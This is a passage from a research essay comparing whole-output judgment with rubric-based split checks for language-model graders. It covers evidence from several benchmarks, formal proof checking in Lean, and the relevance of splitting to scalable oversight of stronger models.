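The GPT-5-based grader agreed less with experts when judging capable OpenAI models, and it could not reliably grade 12 of the 220 tasks. OpenAI does not use it to replace experts. The 66% agreement rate measures the judge and the rubric together, so it doesn't show whether the rubric helped or whether separate checks would have done better.

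Both benchmarks are better evidence about experts than about weak judges. The judges were knowledgeable people paid to spend up to an hour or more on each comparison, with a professional's finished work beside them. Someone without that knowledge may be unable to make the same judgment.

### Whether anyone can audit the verdict

The main objection to whole-output judgment is that outsiders cannot easily check how the judge reached a verdict. Nagl calls grading auditable when people can check the standard, how the grader applied it to each answer, and the final decision. In *GDPval*, Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on aesthetics and GPT-5 on following instructions. Which model ranks higher therefore depends on how much each expert cared about aesthetics, but the experts did not have to state any weights. With a weighted rubric, a reader who disagreed could change the weights and recalculate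 the score.

Written reasons help, and both benchmarks collected them, but a judge can write a persuasive reason for a verdict that rested on something else. Zheng and colleagues found that language-model judges favour long answers, and people have similar biases. According to Nagl, law grades rise with length, legal jargon and legible handwriting. Length may partly reflect better content, but handwriting has nothing to do with legal skill. Blind comparison does not fully solve the problem either, because *GDPval*'s experts may have recognized OpenAI's models by their dashes, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name.

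Supporters of whole-output judgment can answer that criterion marks may only hide such impressions, as in Sadler's adjusted mark sheets. A method that is easier to audit is also not necessarily more accurate. In one study that Nagl cites, attorneys ranked legal answers written at three levels of quality, and pairwise comparisons recovered the order better than rubric scores. Nagl still recommends rubrics for exams, because students can't learn from a comparison what was missing, and examiners have little to review.

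### Where the predictions differ

Both sides accept that a good rubric can help a judge. They disagree about what happens when the judge has to give separate verdicts and a rule combines them.

| Test | If small checks are easier | If judging the whole is better |
|---|---|---|
| The same judge assesses the same outputs both ways | Separate checks agree more with experts | Whole-output verdicts agree as much or more |
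| Researchers replace a weak judge with a stronger one | Splitting helps the weak judge most | The stronger judge gains nothing from splitting, or does worse |
| The author adds more criteria | The combined score moves closer to the expert's verdict | A gap remains, especially where quality depends on how parts fit |
| Someone pads an answer or polishes its style | Separate checks change less than the overall score | The impression also affects the separate checks |
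| An output passes every criterion but the overall verdict is poor | Closer inspection often shows a biased impression | Closer inspection often shows a real fault that the list missed |

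## The view that it depends on the property being judged

A third position is that small checks work well for some properties of an output and badly for others. Checking that a report has a title page differs greatly from checking that its argument is coherent, so one answer is unlikely to cover both. Chen and colleagues come close to this view. They note that yes/no criteria arise naturally in instruction-following and factual accuracy, where a judge can verify each item objectively, but they find rubrics poorly suited to tasks that allow many valid answers.

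The position needs a definition of splitting. Suppose an output has n parts, such as claims or steps. A property P splits if someone can write a list of checks such that

P holds ⇔ c₁, c₂, …, cₘ all pass

and each check needs at most k of the n parts, where k is small. If k is 1, the judge can look at each part alone. If k is 2, the judge has to compare parts two at a time. If k equals n, a single check requires the whole output, and splitting gains nothing.

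### Required items and forbidden ones

Some properties consist entirely of local facts. Suppose an employer wants every job advertisement to give the salary, the place of work and the closing date. A judge can look for each item separately, and an advertisement with all three meets the requirement by definition. Most formatting rules work this way.

Other properties hold only if no part of the output violates them. A hospital might require that a published case report never name the patient. One name on page 30 breaks the rule, so a check has to cover every page, but forty judges could read one page each. Small error rates add up, as they do with long rubrics. If judges wrongly flag 2% of clean pages, independently of one another, a clean 40-page report passes only about 45% of the time.

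A slightly different rule, that nobody should be able to identify the patient, is much harder to split into local checks. The age on page 3, the village on page 12 and the unusual job on page 30 may each be harmless alone but together identify one person.

Factual precision, the share of an output's claims that are true, can be judged well one claim at a time if each claim makes sense on its own. Completeness is harder to judge this way because omitted content doesn't appear in any part of the text. If an expert has listed the necessary content, a judge can look for one item at a time, but otherwise the judge has to know what a complete answer would contain.

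### Relations between parts

Each claim in a report can be plausible on its own even when two of them contradict each other. Comparing every pair of 40 claims takes 780 checks (40 × 39 / 2) and can still miss a contradiction that involves three or more claims. Song, Son and Lee (2025), in *Introducing Verification Task of Set Consistency with Set-Consistency Energy Networks*, give an example with three statements: a train arrives at 8 or at 9, it does not arrive at 8, and it does not arrive at 9. Any two can be true together, but not all three. Checking every group of three among 40 claims takes 9,880 checks.

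Larger groups can cause the same problem. *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) describes chains of claims that conflict only when the judge considers all of them. For example, suppose 40 people sit in a circle after voting for one of two candidates, and each of 40 claims states whether a different pair of neighbours voted the same way or differently. Going once around the circle leads back to the first person's vote, so the number of "differently" claims must be even. If it is odd, the 40 claims cannot all be true, but any 39 of them can be.

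Here k is 40, so no check of fewer than 40 claims can find the fault. But a judge who sees all the claims only has to count. A property that can't be split into local checks can therefore still be easy to judge as a whole.

Checking pairs also produces false alarms. If a judge wrongly sees a contradiction in 1% of compatible pairs, and these errors are independent, a consistent report with 780 pairs passes about one time in 2,500. Song and colleagues found signs of this problem when they had GPT-4o judge sets of statements, either all at once or pair by pair. They scored the verdicts with macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for the two possible answers and reaches 1 when every verdict is right.

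| Material | Whole set at once | Pair by pair |
|---|---|---|
| Logical sentences like those about the train | 0.710 | 0.493 |
| Questions with answers | 0.926 | 0.566 |

A judge that called every set inconsistent would have scored 0.416. In the question-and-answer material, every inconsistent set contained two answers that directly contradicted each other, so pairwise checks could in principle have caught them all. False alarms probably explain the gap, because pairwise checking tended to label sets inconsistent. GPT-4o is an old model, and a more careful judge should show a smaller gap.

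Splitting can still help if the judge's earlier answers determine what to check next. In a method by He and colleagues, the judge first considers the entire set of claims. If it finds a conflict, a search procedure presents smaller groups, keeping other claims in view, until it has isolated the conflict. In tests on sets of about 30 claims, the judge had to remove contradictions and keep everything else. On one dataset, Claude Opus 4.6 kept 57% of the claims it should have kept when it did the job in one step, and 97% with the search. On another, the single step did slightly better, with 98% against 96%. All the conflicts in the first dataset were between two claims, so its results are weak evidence about conflicts among three or more.

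Code has relations of this kind too. Both of these functions do exactly what their descriptions promise:

```python
def fuel_needed(distance_km):
    """Return the fuel for a trip, in litres."""
    return 0.07 * distance_km

def fuel_cost(amount):
    """Return the price in dollars of an amount in US gallons."""
    return 3.50 * amount

cost = fuel_cost(fuel_needed(500))
```

The trip takes 35 litres, which should cost about $32, but the last line gives $122.50 because `fuel_cost` treats the litres as gallons. A judge who tested each function against its description would pass both. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because nobody had noticed a similar mismatch between metric and US customary units.

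Programmers can make this relation easier to check by attaching a unit to every quantity, so that the computer rejects litres where a function takes gallons. Rubric writers can also ask about relations directly. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) recommends asking, for example, whether "key intermediate links support the final result", rather than only checking whether an output mentions A or B.

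The style guide in *Rubricon* (2026), a system that generates rubrics, requires each criterion to be self-contained and to test only one requirement. A criterion could satisfy both rules and still depend on the whole output. For example, a judge would have to read an entire report to check that "the conclusion follows from the evidence."

### Properties of the whole

Whether a long argument supports its conclusion depends on all of its steps. Suppose a report argues in ten steps that a town needs a new bridge. Each step has a 90% chance of being right if the steps before it are right, and the conclusion requires all ten. A judge who saw one step at a time would reasonably call each one well supported, but the whole argument has only about a 35% chance of holding (0.9¹⁰).

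Judges could avoid this mistake if they reported probabilities and a rule multiplied them. That would not help if the report used "traffic" to mean cars in step 2 and all travellers in step 9, or never considered a cheaper ferry. Someone has to follow the whole argument to notice such faults.

Originality is harder still, because it depends on comparison with other works. Zou and Xu (2026), in *Creative Quality Alignment*, argue that the qualities of a story also depend on one another. A character's psychology affects which events make sense, and those events limit the tone. A story can also succeed in a way that no rubric writer foresaw. Zou and Xu abandoned their own detailed scheme for scoring literary qualities separately, which fits their argument. Their main experiment is less relevant because it measures how a small model's predictions changed after training on about 100 expert explanations,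 not whether rubrics miss good writing.

Chen and colleagues also cite a mathematical proof that every fixed, finite list of criteria has zero correlation with some possible standard of quality. The proof rules out a universal rubric, but it cannot show that rubrics fail for essays or medical advice, because that standard may be one that nobody holds.

### Refuting and confirming

A criterion is necessary if no good output can fail it. When every criterion on a list is necessary,

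good output ⇒ c₁, c₂, …, cₙ all pass

and a single failure is enough to reject the output. A dangerous paracetamol dose makes the chatbot's answer unacceptable however clearly it explains when to call a doctor. The reverse does not follow, because the list may omit something important, as Sparrow's list of rules did.

*KWBench* (2026), which tests whether models notice unstated problems in professional work, uses mandatory criteria in this way. An output that fails one is unreliable whatever its other qualities. *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026) sets a much more demanding standard: an answer that meets every positive criterion and triggers no negative one must be of high quality. To meet this standard, the rubric writer has to anticipate every way an answer could go wrong. As a partial safeguard, *KWBench* has rubric writers list common errors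 in advance, and it treats a rubric as too easy if an answer containing those errors would pass the mandatory criteria. This check cannot reveal errors missing from the list.

A weighted sum can hide a decisive failure. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) recommends calculating what share of the points an answer keeps if it fails an essential requirement but meets all the other criteria. Under the paracetamol rubric, an answer with the wrong dose could still score 7 out of 10.

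Rejecting an output over one failed check is also unfair if the criterion was not necessary. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026), a judge using six hand-written checks caught every flawed report and passed 95.8% of the correct ones. With only two of those checks, it still passed 95.8% of the correct reports but caught just 52.1% of the flawed ones. With eight automatically generated checks, it passed only 2.1% of the correct reports. Nearly every generated check that failed a correct report was for content the task did not require, such as a recommendation to disable anonymous access.

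Looking for faults also helps weak judges because they can point to a fault and let someone else check it. A judge who finds nothing wrong has no comparable evidence. Chen and colleagues describe Implicit Error Counting, a method that scores an output by its errors on the grounds that mistakes are easier to list than all the ways of being right. The method seems better suited to ruling out bad essays than to recognizing excellent ones, since an essay without errors can still be dull.

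### Formal proof as the best case

Mathematical proof is the best case for local checking. *Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) gives a definition that goes back to David Hilbert, in which a formal proof is a list of statements A₁, …, Aₙ. Each statement Aᵢ is either an axiom or follows from two earlier statements, Aⱼ and "Aⱼ implies Aᵢ". The last statement is the theorem.

To check line 900, a program might need only line 12, which states Aⱼ, and line 640, which states that Aⱼ implies line 900. If the proof names the lines it relies on, this check reads three lines (k = 3) no matter how long the proof is. If every line passes, the theorem is proved, so passing all the checks confirms the property. The participants in Ought's film-review experiment had no such rule for checking steps and had to estimate whether each one was likely to hold.

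Lean, a widely used proof checker, applies the same principle with a richer set of rules. It can certify a proof by an author far more capable than the program, because the author has already done the hard work of finding the steps. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The result implies that, for many optimization problems, finding even a slightly better approximation than standard methods give is NP-hard, so a fast algorithm for it is unlikely to exist. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) reported that the proof came with a Lean certificate, although almost no human had yet understood the proof. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, described the code at the centre of the proof as "some alien craziness".

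This kind of judge needs no mathematical insight, but it may need a powerful computer. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) reports that an AI project by Anthropic produced 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days to prove Fermat's Last Theorem. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, describes an attempt to check those lines. The blogger's machine ran out of memory, and the check needed one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. The checker must also be free of serious bugs. In 2026, Lean's developers had to deal with one that affected the core program on which all its verdicts depend.

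Most outputs cannot take this form. Even ordinary written proofs leave out steps, and judging a missing step can be as hard as judging the whole proof.

### Whether the theorem is the intended one

Lean checks that a proof establishes a formal statement, but someone still has to judge whether that statement means what its author intended. Xena gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

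for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

In Lean, the natural numbers include 0, so a = b = c = 0 with n = 3 is a counterexample. Lean accepts the false statement as well-formed but would reject any attempted proof of it. An error that made the theorem too easy would be more dangerous. If the author had excluded zero but written "n = 4" instead of "n ≥ 3", Lean would accept a proof of a special case that Fermat himself could prove.

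Physicists met this problem when they reviewed OpenAI's 2026 proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, exists as a mathematical theory in four dimensions. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), they write that the hard question was "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". OpenAI's first formal theorem was slightly too weak to establish that the theory was Yang–Mills. The reviewers wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them.

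Reading the statement can itself take a lot of work. Xena describes a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a famous theorem in algebra. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The blogger had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases in the classification. The best evidence that the definitions were correct was that the proof worked, presumably because a mistake in them would probably have made the theorem false.

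Sometimes the formal theorem is different from the paper's main theorem, as in about 38 of the 290 OpenAI results with Lean code that Xena discusses. OpenAI had not claimed that the code stated the main theorem, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed it did.

The formal proof can also differ from the written one. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) found such a mismatch in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. The mismatch does not undermine the theorem that Lean checked, but it means Lean's check is no evidence that the written argument is correct.

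DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, object that mathematicians come to believe a theorem by reading it, criticizing it and using it. Their objection applies more to whether a proof is understood than to whether it is valid. Lean can establish that a theorem holds even if nobody learns why, but judging whether a proof is illuminating still requires considering the whole proof.

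With a formal proof, the difficult judgment is therefore about the statement rather than the proof, and the statement is usually much shorter. The pharmacist who turned a dosing rule into a range in millilitres did something similar. But no one has a formal statement of "good medical advice", so a rubric for it cannot offer the same guarantee as a formal proof.

### How far common properties split

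Some properties, such as the safety of a plan, may need one method for rejecting and another for approving. One step is enough to reject a cleaning plan if it tells someone to drink bleach. Approving a plan also requires checking how its steps combine. Bleaching a sink and descaling it with acid are both ordinary jobs, but doing one straight after the other can release chlorine gas. Some steps are also safe only in certain settings. The first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course 37 seconds after launch in 1996, partly because its software contained code intended only for the older Ariane 4.

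| Property | How far it splits | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Format | Almost completely | A judge or a program can find or count each required feature. |
| Factual precision | Mostly | A judge can check each claim separately if it makes sense alone, but true claims can still mislead together. |
| Completeness | Well, given a list of necessary content | Without the list, the judge has to know what is missing. |
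| Logical validity | Completely in formal proofs, partly in prose | A formal proof states every step, while prose skips steps and uses words in shifting senses. |
| Coherence | Poorly | A conflict can involve any number of parts, and checking every combination is impractical. |
| Originality | Hardly at all | A judge can check passages for copying, but has to compare the whole work with others to see what is new. |
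| Safety of a plan | Well for rejecting, poorly for approving | One dangerous step is enough to reject a plan, but harmless steps can be dangerous in combination. |

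## Whether splitting raises accuracy when the judge and instructions are the same

If splitting itself makes judging easier, a judge should be more accurate when it judges each criterion separately than when it judges the whole output at once, with everything else unchanged. Most published comparisons also change other things.

Suppose one prompt asks only whether the paracetamol answer is good, and another lists the doctor's five criteria and asks for a verdict on each. The second prompt includes the information that other fever remedies may contain paracetamol. If the judge then notices the missing warning, that information alone may be the reason, rather than the separate verdicts. To test this, a researcher would have to add the same five criteria to the first prompt and still ask for a single verdict.

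Let A(detail, form) be the judge's accuracy with short or long instructions and with a whole or split verdict. The usual comparison measures

A(long, split) − A(short, whole) = [A(long, split) − A(long, whole)] + [A(long, whole) − A(short, whole)]

The first bracket is the effect of splitting, and the second is the effect of better instructions. A study cannot separate these effects unless it includes a condition with long instructions and a single verdict.

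Tuning against human labels causes a similar problem. Developers often choose or reword criteria after comparing the judge's verdicts with human ones, as Mu and colleagues did for Rule-Based Rewards, but they rarely put the same work into the whole-output prompt. Checking each criterion separately also lets the judge read the output many times. Voting over the same number of readings would remove some of a whole-output judge's random errors too.

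### The same checks as a list and as a paragraph

*Rubrics Carry the Standard* comes close to isolating the effect of splitting. Its main judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5, graded reports on security weaknesses in invented cloud systems. The researchers had planted faults in the reports, so they knew which reports should fail. They gave the judge no checks, six hand-written checks as a list, or the same six checks as a paragraph to read as a whole.

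| Instructions | Verdicts | Correct reports passed | Reports that missed a weakness caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | One overall | 100% | 0% |
| Six checks in a paragraph | One overall | 97.9% | 100% |
| Six checks in a list | One per check, all must pass | 95.8% | 100% |

All of the improvement in catching missed weaknesses came from telling the judge what to look for. The judge graded 24 correct reports twice, so the difference between 95.8% and 97.9% is one verdict out of 48. Both forms scored so close to perfect that the test could not have detected a small benefit from splitting.

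Bad criteria were equally harmful whether written as a list or as a paragraph. In both cases, the judge passed 4.2% of correct reports when given twelve generated checks, many of which demanded content that the task did not require.

The format of the checks did matter on RAGTruth, a collection of answers and summaries in which people had marked claims the sources did not support. The judge passed 41.2% of the faithful responses when given ten general checks as a list, and 75.0% when given the same checks as a paragraph. The researchers attribute the difference to the aggregation rule, since one "no" on the list fails a response, whereas a judge reading the paragraph can still pass a response that contains a borderline inference.

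The study also reports the judge's balanced accuracy, which averages how often it passed good outputs and how often it caught bad ones, when it had no checks. On RAGTruth, this was 84% without checks, 85% with a list of three and 68% with a list of ten. On SummEdits, a set of summaries that people had marked as consistent or inconsistent with their source, the figures were 84%, 82% and 80%. So on human-labelled data, general checklists raised balanced accuracy by at most one percentage point.

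These lists used joint checking, so the results leave open whether isolated checking would have done better.

### Splitting the answer or the reference

Zhang kept the judge and the inputs the same and wrote instructions of similar length and detail for four ways of judging. The judge saw a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and decided whether the reference fully supported the candidate, partly supported it or did not support it. A candidate that was correct but left out part of the reference counted as partly supported. Each method used a single call:

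- Judge the whole candidate for correctness, completeness and unsupported detail.
- List the candidate's claims and check each one against the reference.
- List the reference's claims and check whether the candidate covers each one.
- Make both lists.

The questions came from three datasets, 200 from each. TruthfulQA has questions that invite common misconceptions, ASQA has ambiguous questions whose full answer covers several readings, and QAMPARI has questions with many correct answers. Each question had two candidate answers, one of which was a copy of the reference answer. The other was wrong in TruthfulQA and contained about half of the correct answers in ASQA and QAMPARI.

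| What the judge splits | ASQA, Opus 4.6 | ASQA, GPT-4.1 | ASQA, Gemini Flash Lite | QAMPARI, all three | TruthfulQA, all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.0% | 72.0% | 69.8% | 99.3–99.8% | 93.0–97.0% |
| The candidate | 77.8% | 56.5% | 55.0% | 92.8–97.5% | 96.3–97.8% |
| The reference | 97.5% | 93.3% | 86.8% | 99.5–99.8% | 95.5–98.5% |
| Both | 90.0% | 80.3% | 75.5% | 98.3–99.3% | 96.8–98.0% |

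On ASQA, judging the whole candidate beat splitting it by 7.25 to 15.5 points. That range includes a fourth judge, Sonnet 4.6, which was tested with only those two methods. Splitting the reference beat judging the whole candidate by 12.5 to 21.3 points but used 28–29% more tokens.

One ASQA candidate, for example, gives 6 December 1865 as the date the Thirteenth Amendment to the US constitution was ratified, but leaves out the amendment's passage, which the reference also covers. Every claim in the candidate is true, so a list of those claims doesn't reveal the omission, whereas a list made from the reference includes an item the candidate doesn't cover. GPT-4.1 recognized 16% of the incomplete ASQA answers when it split the candidate and 87% when it split the reference. With the candidate split, it scored 56.5% overall, not much better than the 50% it would have got by calling every answer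 fully supported.

On TruthfulQA, by contrast, splitting the candidate beat judging the whole by 0.5 to 3.25 points, although the difference was statistically clear only for Gemini Flash Lite and Sonnet 4.6. The wrong answers in TruthfulQA contradict the reference, so a judge can find the fault by checking what the candidate claims.

A rubric written in advance resembles the list made from the reference because both describe what a good answer should contain. In that respect, Zhang's results support rubric checking. They are evidence against the common practice of breaking an output into claims and verifying each one when the aim is to judge more than factual precision.

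### How well Zhang's controls work

The whole-answer prompt mentioned completeness, and the prompt for splitting the candidate did not. The experiment was meant to avoid this confound, so Zhang wrote two more versions of each prompt, including a candidate-splitting version that explicitly asked for completeness. On 50 ASQA candidates, Opus 4.6 scored 78% with each of the three candidate-splitting prompts and 88% to 94% with the whole-answer prompts. Changing the output length limit did not remove the gap either.

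In another control, Zhang gave judges the whole-answer rubric and told them not to split the candidate, but required them to fill in the same lists of claims as the candidate-splitting judges. Accuracy fell from 88% to 80% for Opus 4.6 and from 72% to 62% for GPT-4.1. Splitting the candidate gave 78% and 58%, so most of the gap between whole-answer judging and splitting appeared when only the output format changed. This control is harder to interpret because the judges may have split the candidate anyway to fill in the lists, or the format may have affected them in another way. The drops from the format change also amount to only four and five verdicts out of 50.

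The order of the output matters too, because Zhang's format puts the verdict before the lists of claims. Language models write from beginning to end, so a judge following this format commits to a verdict before writing down any checks. It also chooses the overall verdict itself, whereas in rubric checking a fixed rule determines it. The experiment is therefore better evidence about where to direct a judge's attention than about the value of working through separate checks.

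The labels also limit the results. Zhang made the incomplete ASQA answers by leaving out half of the reference's items, which is almost exactly what splitting the reference tests for. When Zhang labelled 60 candidates by hand, nine of the incomplete ASQA answers seemed correct enough to count as fully supported. Against these labels, the order of the methods reversed for all three judges. Splitting the candidate got 54 or 55 right, judging the whole got 52 or 53, and splitting the reference got 50 to 52. The differences are tiny, and one person supplied all the labels, possibly after seeing the judges' verdicts. But they show that the best method depends on whether an incomplete answer counts as a bad one.

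Zhang also tested answers written by language models. Judging the candidate as a whole again matched more labels than splitting it. With GPT-4.1, for example, judging the whole matched 113 of 200 labels and splitting matched 76. But the labels were poor, because nobody had checked that the answers labelled complete were complete, and a quarter of the supposedly shortened ones still had all their content.

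### How much human labels can explain

Marcheggiani and colleagues (September 2026) found that decomposition gave no gain over a fair baseline, and attributed earlier gains to human labels. Work on other judging methods suggests how a few labels could produce such gains.

*Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?* (2026) describes programs that grade how relevant a passage is to a search topic. Giving the model that writes the programs 16 human labels per topic raised agreement with human assessors, measured by alpha, by 0.096 to 0.166. More than half of the gain came from the first four labels, one for each grade, probably because written guidelines don't specify exactly where assessors separate the grades and the examples show this. Language-model judges also improved when they received the labels. A researcher who gave such labels only to the split judge could easily attribute the resulting improvement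 to splitting.

Clarifying the wording without using labels seems to improve accuracy less. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 clarified the guidelines of three human-labelled benchmarks without seeing any labels. Five judges then agreed more with one another, but no more with the human raters than before.

Having labelled examples does not guarantee that splitting raises accuracy, however. In *SESSE* (Lee, Delgeanu and Youssef, 2026), each judge chose the better of two replies in 1,985 labelled pairs from RewardBench, a benchmark for models that score replies. The judge then wrote narrow questions based on the pairs it had got wrong. On 1,000 new pairs, it answered the relevant questions separately, and the majority answer decided the winner.

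| Judge | Whole-output accuracy | Split accuracy | Pairs with tied votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 69.8% | 66.3% | 21.3% |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 88.0% | 82.0% | 2.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.5% | 93.3% | 3.5% |

The accuracies exclude tied pairs. If a coin flip settled each tie, the split method would trail by about 6 points with the first two judges and 2 points with Gemini 2.5 Flash, even though it had learned from labelled errors and used far more computation (about 282 calls per pair at its most thorough setting). However, the whole-output judge had the advantage of reasoning in writing before choosing, while the split judge answered each question with only "A", "B" or "not applicable".

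The averages also obscure a large gain on one group of requests that models should refuse, where splitting raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy from 75.9% to 91.5%. Separate questions about refusal kept the judge from rewarding a generally helpful reply. On harmless requests that looked dangerous, accuracy fell by more than a quarter because the judge applied safety questions that were not relevant.

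### When rubrics hurt and when they help

*Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reports both a large loss and a large gain in accuracy with the same judge. GPT-4o judged which answer was better in 350 pairs from JudgeBench, which covers knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, and in pairs from PPE, a set of human preferences between chatbot replies.

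| How GPT-4o judged | JudgeBench | PPE |
|---|---|---|
| One overall choice without a rubric | 55.6% | 67.1% |
| Rubric written from the question alone | 42.9% | 55.2% |
| Rubric written after reading eight sample answers | 66.8% | 64.7% |
| Refined rubric with equal weights | 70.0% | 71.2% |
| Refined rubric with weights that allow for overlap | 73.3% | 73.7% |

On JudgeBench, judging with the rubric written from the question alone was less accurate than random guessing. Generic criteria may have favoured the wrong answer, or both answers may often have met the same criteria and so tied. More detailed instructions and separate checks do not help if the criteria do not distinguish good answers from bad ones.

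The refined rubrics came from a method, Recursive Rubric Decomposition. A model proposes criteria after reading the eight sample answers. If more than two of the samples satisfy a criterion, the model splits it into narrower ones. The method then discards duplicates, along with any criterion that scores a weak model's answers above a stronger model's. It repeats these steps until the model runs out of useful new criteria, and the average rubric grows from about 7 criteria to 20.

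Much of the gain came from the sample answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a newer model that is better at reasoning than GPT-4o, wrote four of the eight. Many JudgeBench questions have a correct answer, so a judge can use a rubric based on good samples to see what to look for, which the judge without a rubric could not do. When GPT-4o wrote all the samples, the refined rubric scored 57.4% with equal weights, about six more correct pairs out of 350 than with no rubric. With the adjusted weights it scored 62.3%, so 6.7 points of the original 17.7-point gain remained.

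A developer may find it acceptable to pass a stronger model's knowledge to a cheaper judge in this way. In scalable oversight, though, there may be no stronger trusted model to write the samples.

The gain from refining the first rubric is better evidence for narrow criteria, because the first and refined rubrics drew on the same sample answers. With equal weights, refinement raised accuracy by 3.2 points for GPT-4o and 5.1 points for Llama 3.1 405B, though some of this gain may come from discarding bad criteria. With every rubric, the judge checked each criterion separately, and a weighted sum of its verdicts determined the winner. The judge never used a rubric to make a single overall choice, so the experiment cannot show whether separate verdicts improved accuracy.

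### Legal answers and the choice of yardstick

The best-known favourable result comes from Thomson Reuters. Yu, Seedat and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pointwise Scores*, describe a method called DeCE for judging answers to legal questions. It starts from a reference answer in which an attorney has separated the required information from merely helpful material. A language model turns the required information into a list of criteria, and the share of them that an answer meets is its recall, R. The model also lists the points made in the answer and checks each one against the reference. The share that the reference supports is the answer's precision, P. The combined score is

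F₂ = 5PR / (4P + R)

which gives recall more weight than precision.

DeCE's scores correlated with legal experts' scores at 0.78, compared with 0.35 for a judge that gave a single grade from 0 to 4. Both methods used Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge and gave it the reference answer. *Thomson* (2026), a later report from DeCE's developers, concludes that splitting "closes most of the gap" between a simple model judge and the experts.

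But the experts in this comparison had also scored recall and precision separately. Yu and colleagues also had experts give overall grades to a different set of answers, and the paper's appendix compares both methods with those grades.

| Judge | Correlation with experts' combined F₂ scores | Correlation with experts' overall grades |
|---|---|---|
| Single overall grade | 0.35 | 0.59 |
| DeCE | 0.78 | 0.46 |

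Each method agreed better with experts who had graded in the same way. The experts who gave overall grades used the same rubric as the single-grade judge. The second column matters more for predicting an expert's overall verdict, and splitting did worse on it. The two columns are not directly comparable because the F₂ scores cover 100 answers by five models, while the overall grades cover only answers by GPT-4o.

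Yu and colleagues also weighted recall more heavily, partly because DeCE's recall had matched the experts better than its precision had. This weighting probably raised the 0.78 somewhat.

A fairer baseline in the same study is GPTScore, which used the same judge model and reference answers to rate precision and recall without going through lists. Both methods had a correlation of 0.69 on precision, but on recall the correlation was 0.56 for GPTScore and 0.80 for DeCE. This fits Zhang's finding that a list made from the reference helps a judge notice omissions. However, the experts also scored recall criterion by criterion, probably with almost the same list as DeCE, since they had reviewed all 979 criteria and reworded only 12% of them. Part of DeCE's agreement with the experts on recall may therefore come from using nearly the same list.

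### Yes/no questions about summaries

*Ask, Don’t Judge* (Cho, Chawla and colleagues, 2026) presents BinEval, a method that turns a task description into yes/no questions and has a judge answer each one independently. The score for each quality, such as fluency, is the share of its questions answered yes.

NotesByLex's *Decomposing LLM Judge Scores Into Yes/No Questions* gives the main results. On SummEval, a set of summaries with human ratings, BinEval had the highest average rank correlation with the ratings (0.563). It led on coherence, fluency and consistency with the source, while G-Eval, which reasons in writing and then gives one score per quality, led on relevance. BinEval was also narrowly ahead of G-Eval on another set, which tests only factual consistency.

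However, BinEval's leading results used Claude as the judge, while G-Eval used GPT-4. BinEval also beat G-Eval when BinEval used gpt-oss, which NotesByLex calls a weaker model, so Claude's ability cannot fully explain the difference. But gpt-oss is more than two years newer than GPT-4 and may be better at judging summaries. The scale could also matter. A single score from 1 to 5 produces many ties, while the share of yes answers to ten questions can take eleven values. A finer scale can raise a rank correlation even if the judge understands the summaries no better.

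Human labels can also improve a judge. In a separate BinEval experiment, gpt-oss rewrote its own judging prompt after comparing its answers with human ratings, which raised its correlation on fluency by 0.119. Splitting cannot explain this gain, because the judge and the method stayed the same. The same procedure did not raise the correlation on relevance, the quality on which the single score had done better.

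### An experiment that would settle it

A decisive experiment would use one judge, give it the same criteria in every condition except a baseline, and vary only how it applies them. RAND has compared a single rubric prompt with splitting the rubric into separate criteria, but separating all the confounds would take more conditions than those two.

| Condition | What it would reveal |
|---|---|
| One verdict, no criteria | The baseline that many studies use |
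| One verdict, with the criteria in a paragraph | How much the criteria help without splitting |
| Joint checking with a fixed aggregation rule | Whether separate verdicts add anything to the paragraph |
| Joint checking, after which the judge gives its own overall verdict | Whether the checks or the rule cause any difference |
| Isolated checking with the same rule | Whether separate calls help |
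| Repeated whole-output verdicts with the paragraph, using as many calls as isolated checking | Whether extra computation explains the gain |

Researchers would need to let the judge reason up to the same length before each verdict. They could either withhold human labels from every condition or tune each one on the same labelled examples.

One group of experts should give overall verdicts without seeing the criteria, and another should label the individual criteria. This would avoid the problem in DeCE, where each method did best against experts who had graded the same way. The outputs should be complete answers by real models, since artificially shortened ones favour whichever method checks for missing content. The tasks should include some where the main risk is a false claim, some where it is an omission, and some where it is a poor fit between the parts of the answer, because an average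 over all three could hide opposite effects.

The experiment would have to be large. If exactly one method were right on 12% of outputs, and splitting were 3 percentage points more accurate overall, researchers would need about 1,050 outputs for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. To detect it separately for false claims, omissions and poor fit, they would need about that many outputs for each.

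## Whether splitting helps weaker judges more

For scalable oversight, splitting has to close the gap between weak and strong judges, so that a judge can supervise a model it could not otherwise assess. Making every judge five points more accurate would give developers better scores but leave that gap unchanged. Malaquias Junior and colleagues give a reason to expect the gap to close. They write that a single overall score "demands a strong judge to perform the integration reliably", whereas a verdict on one criterion is simpler.

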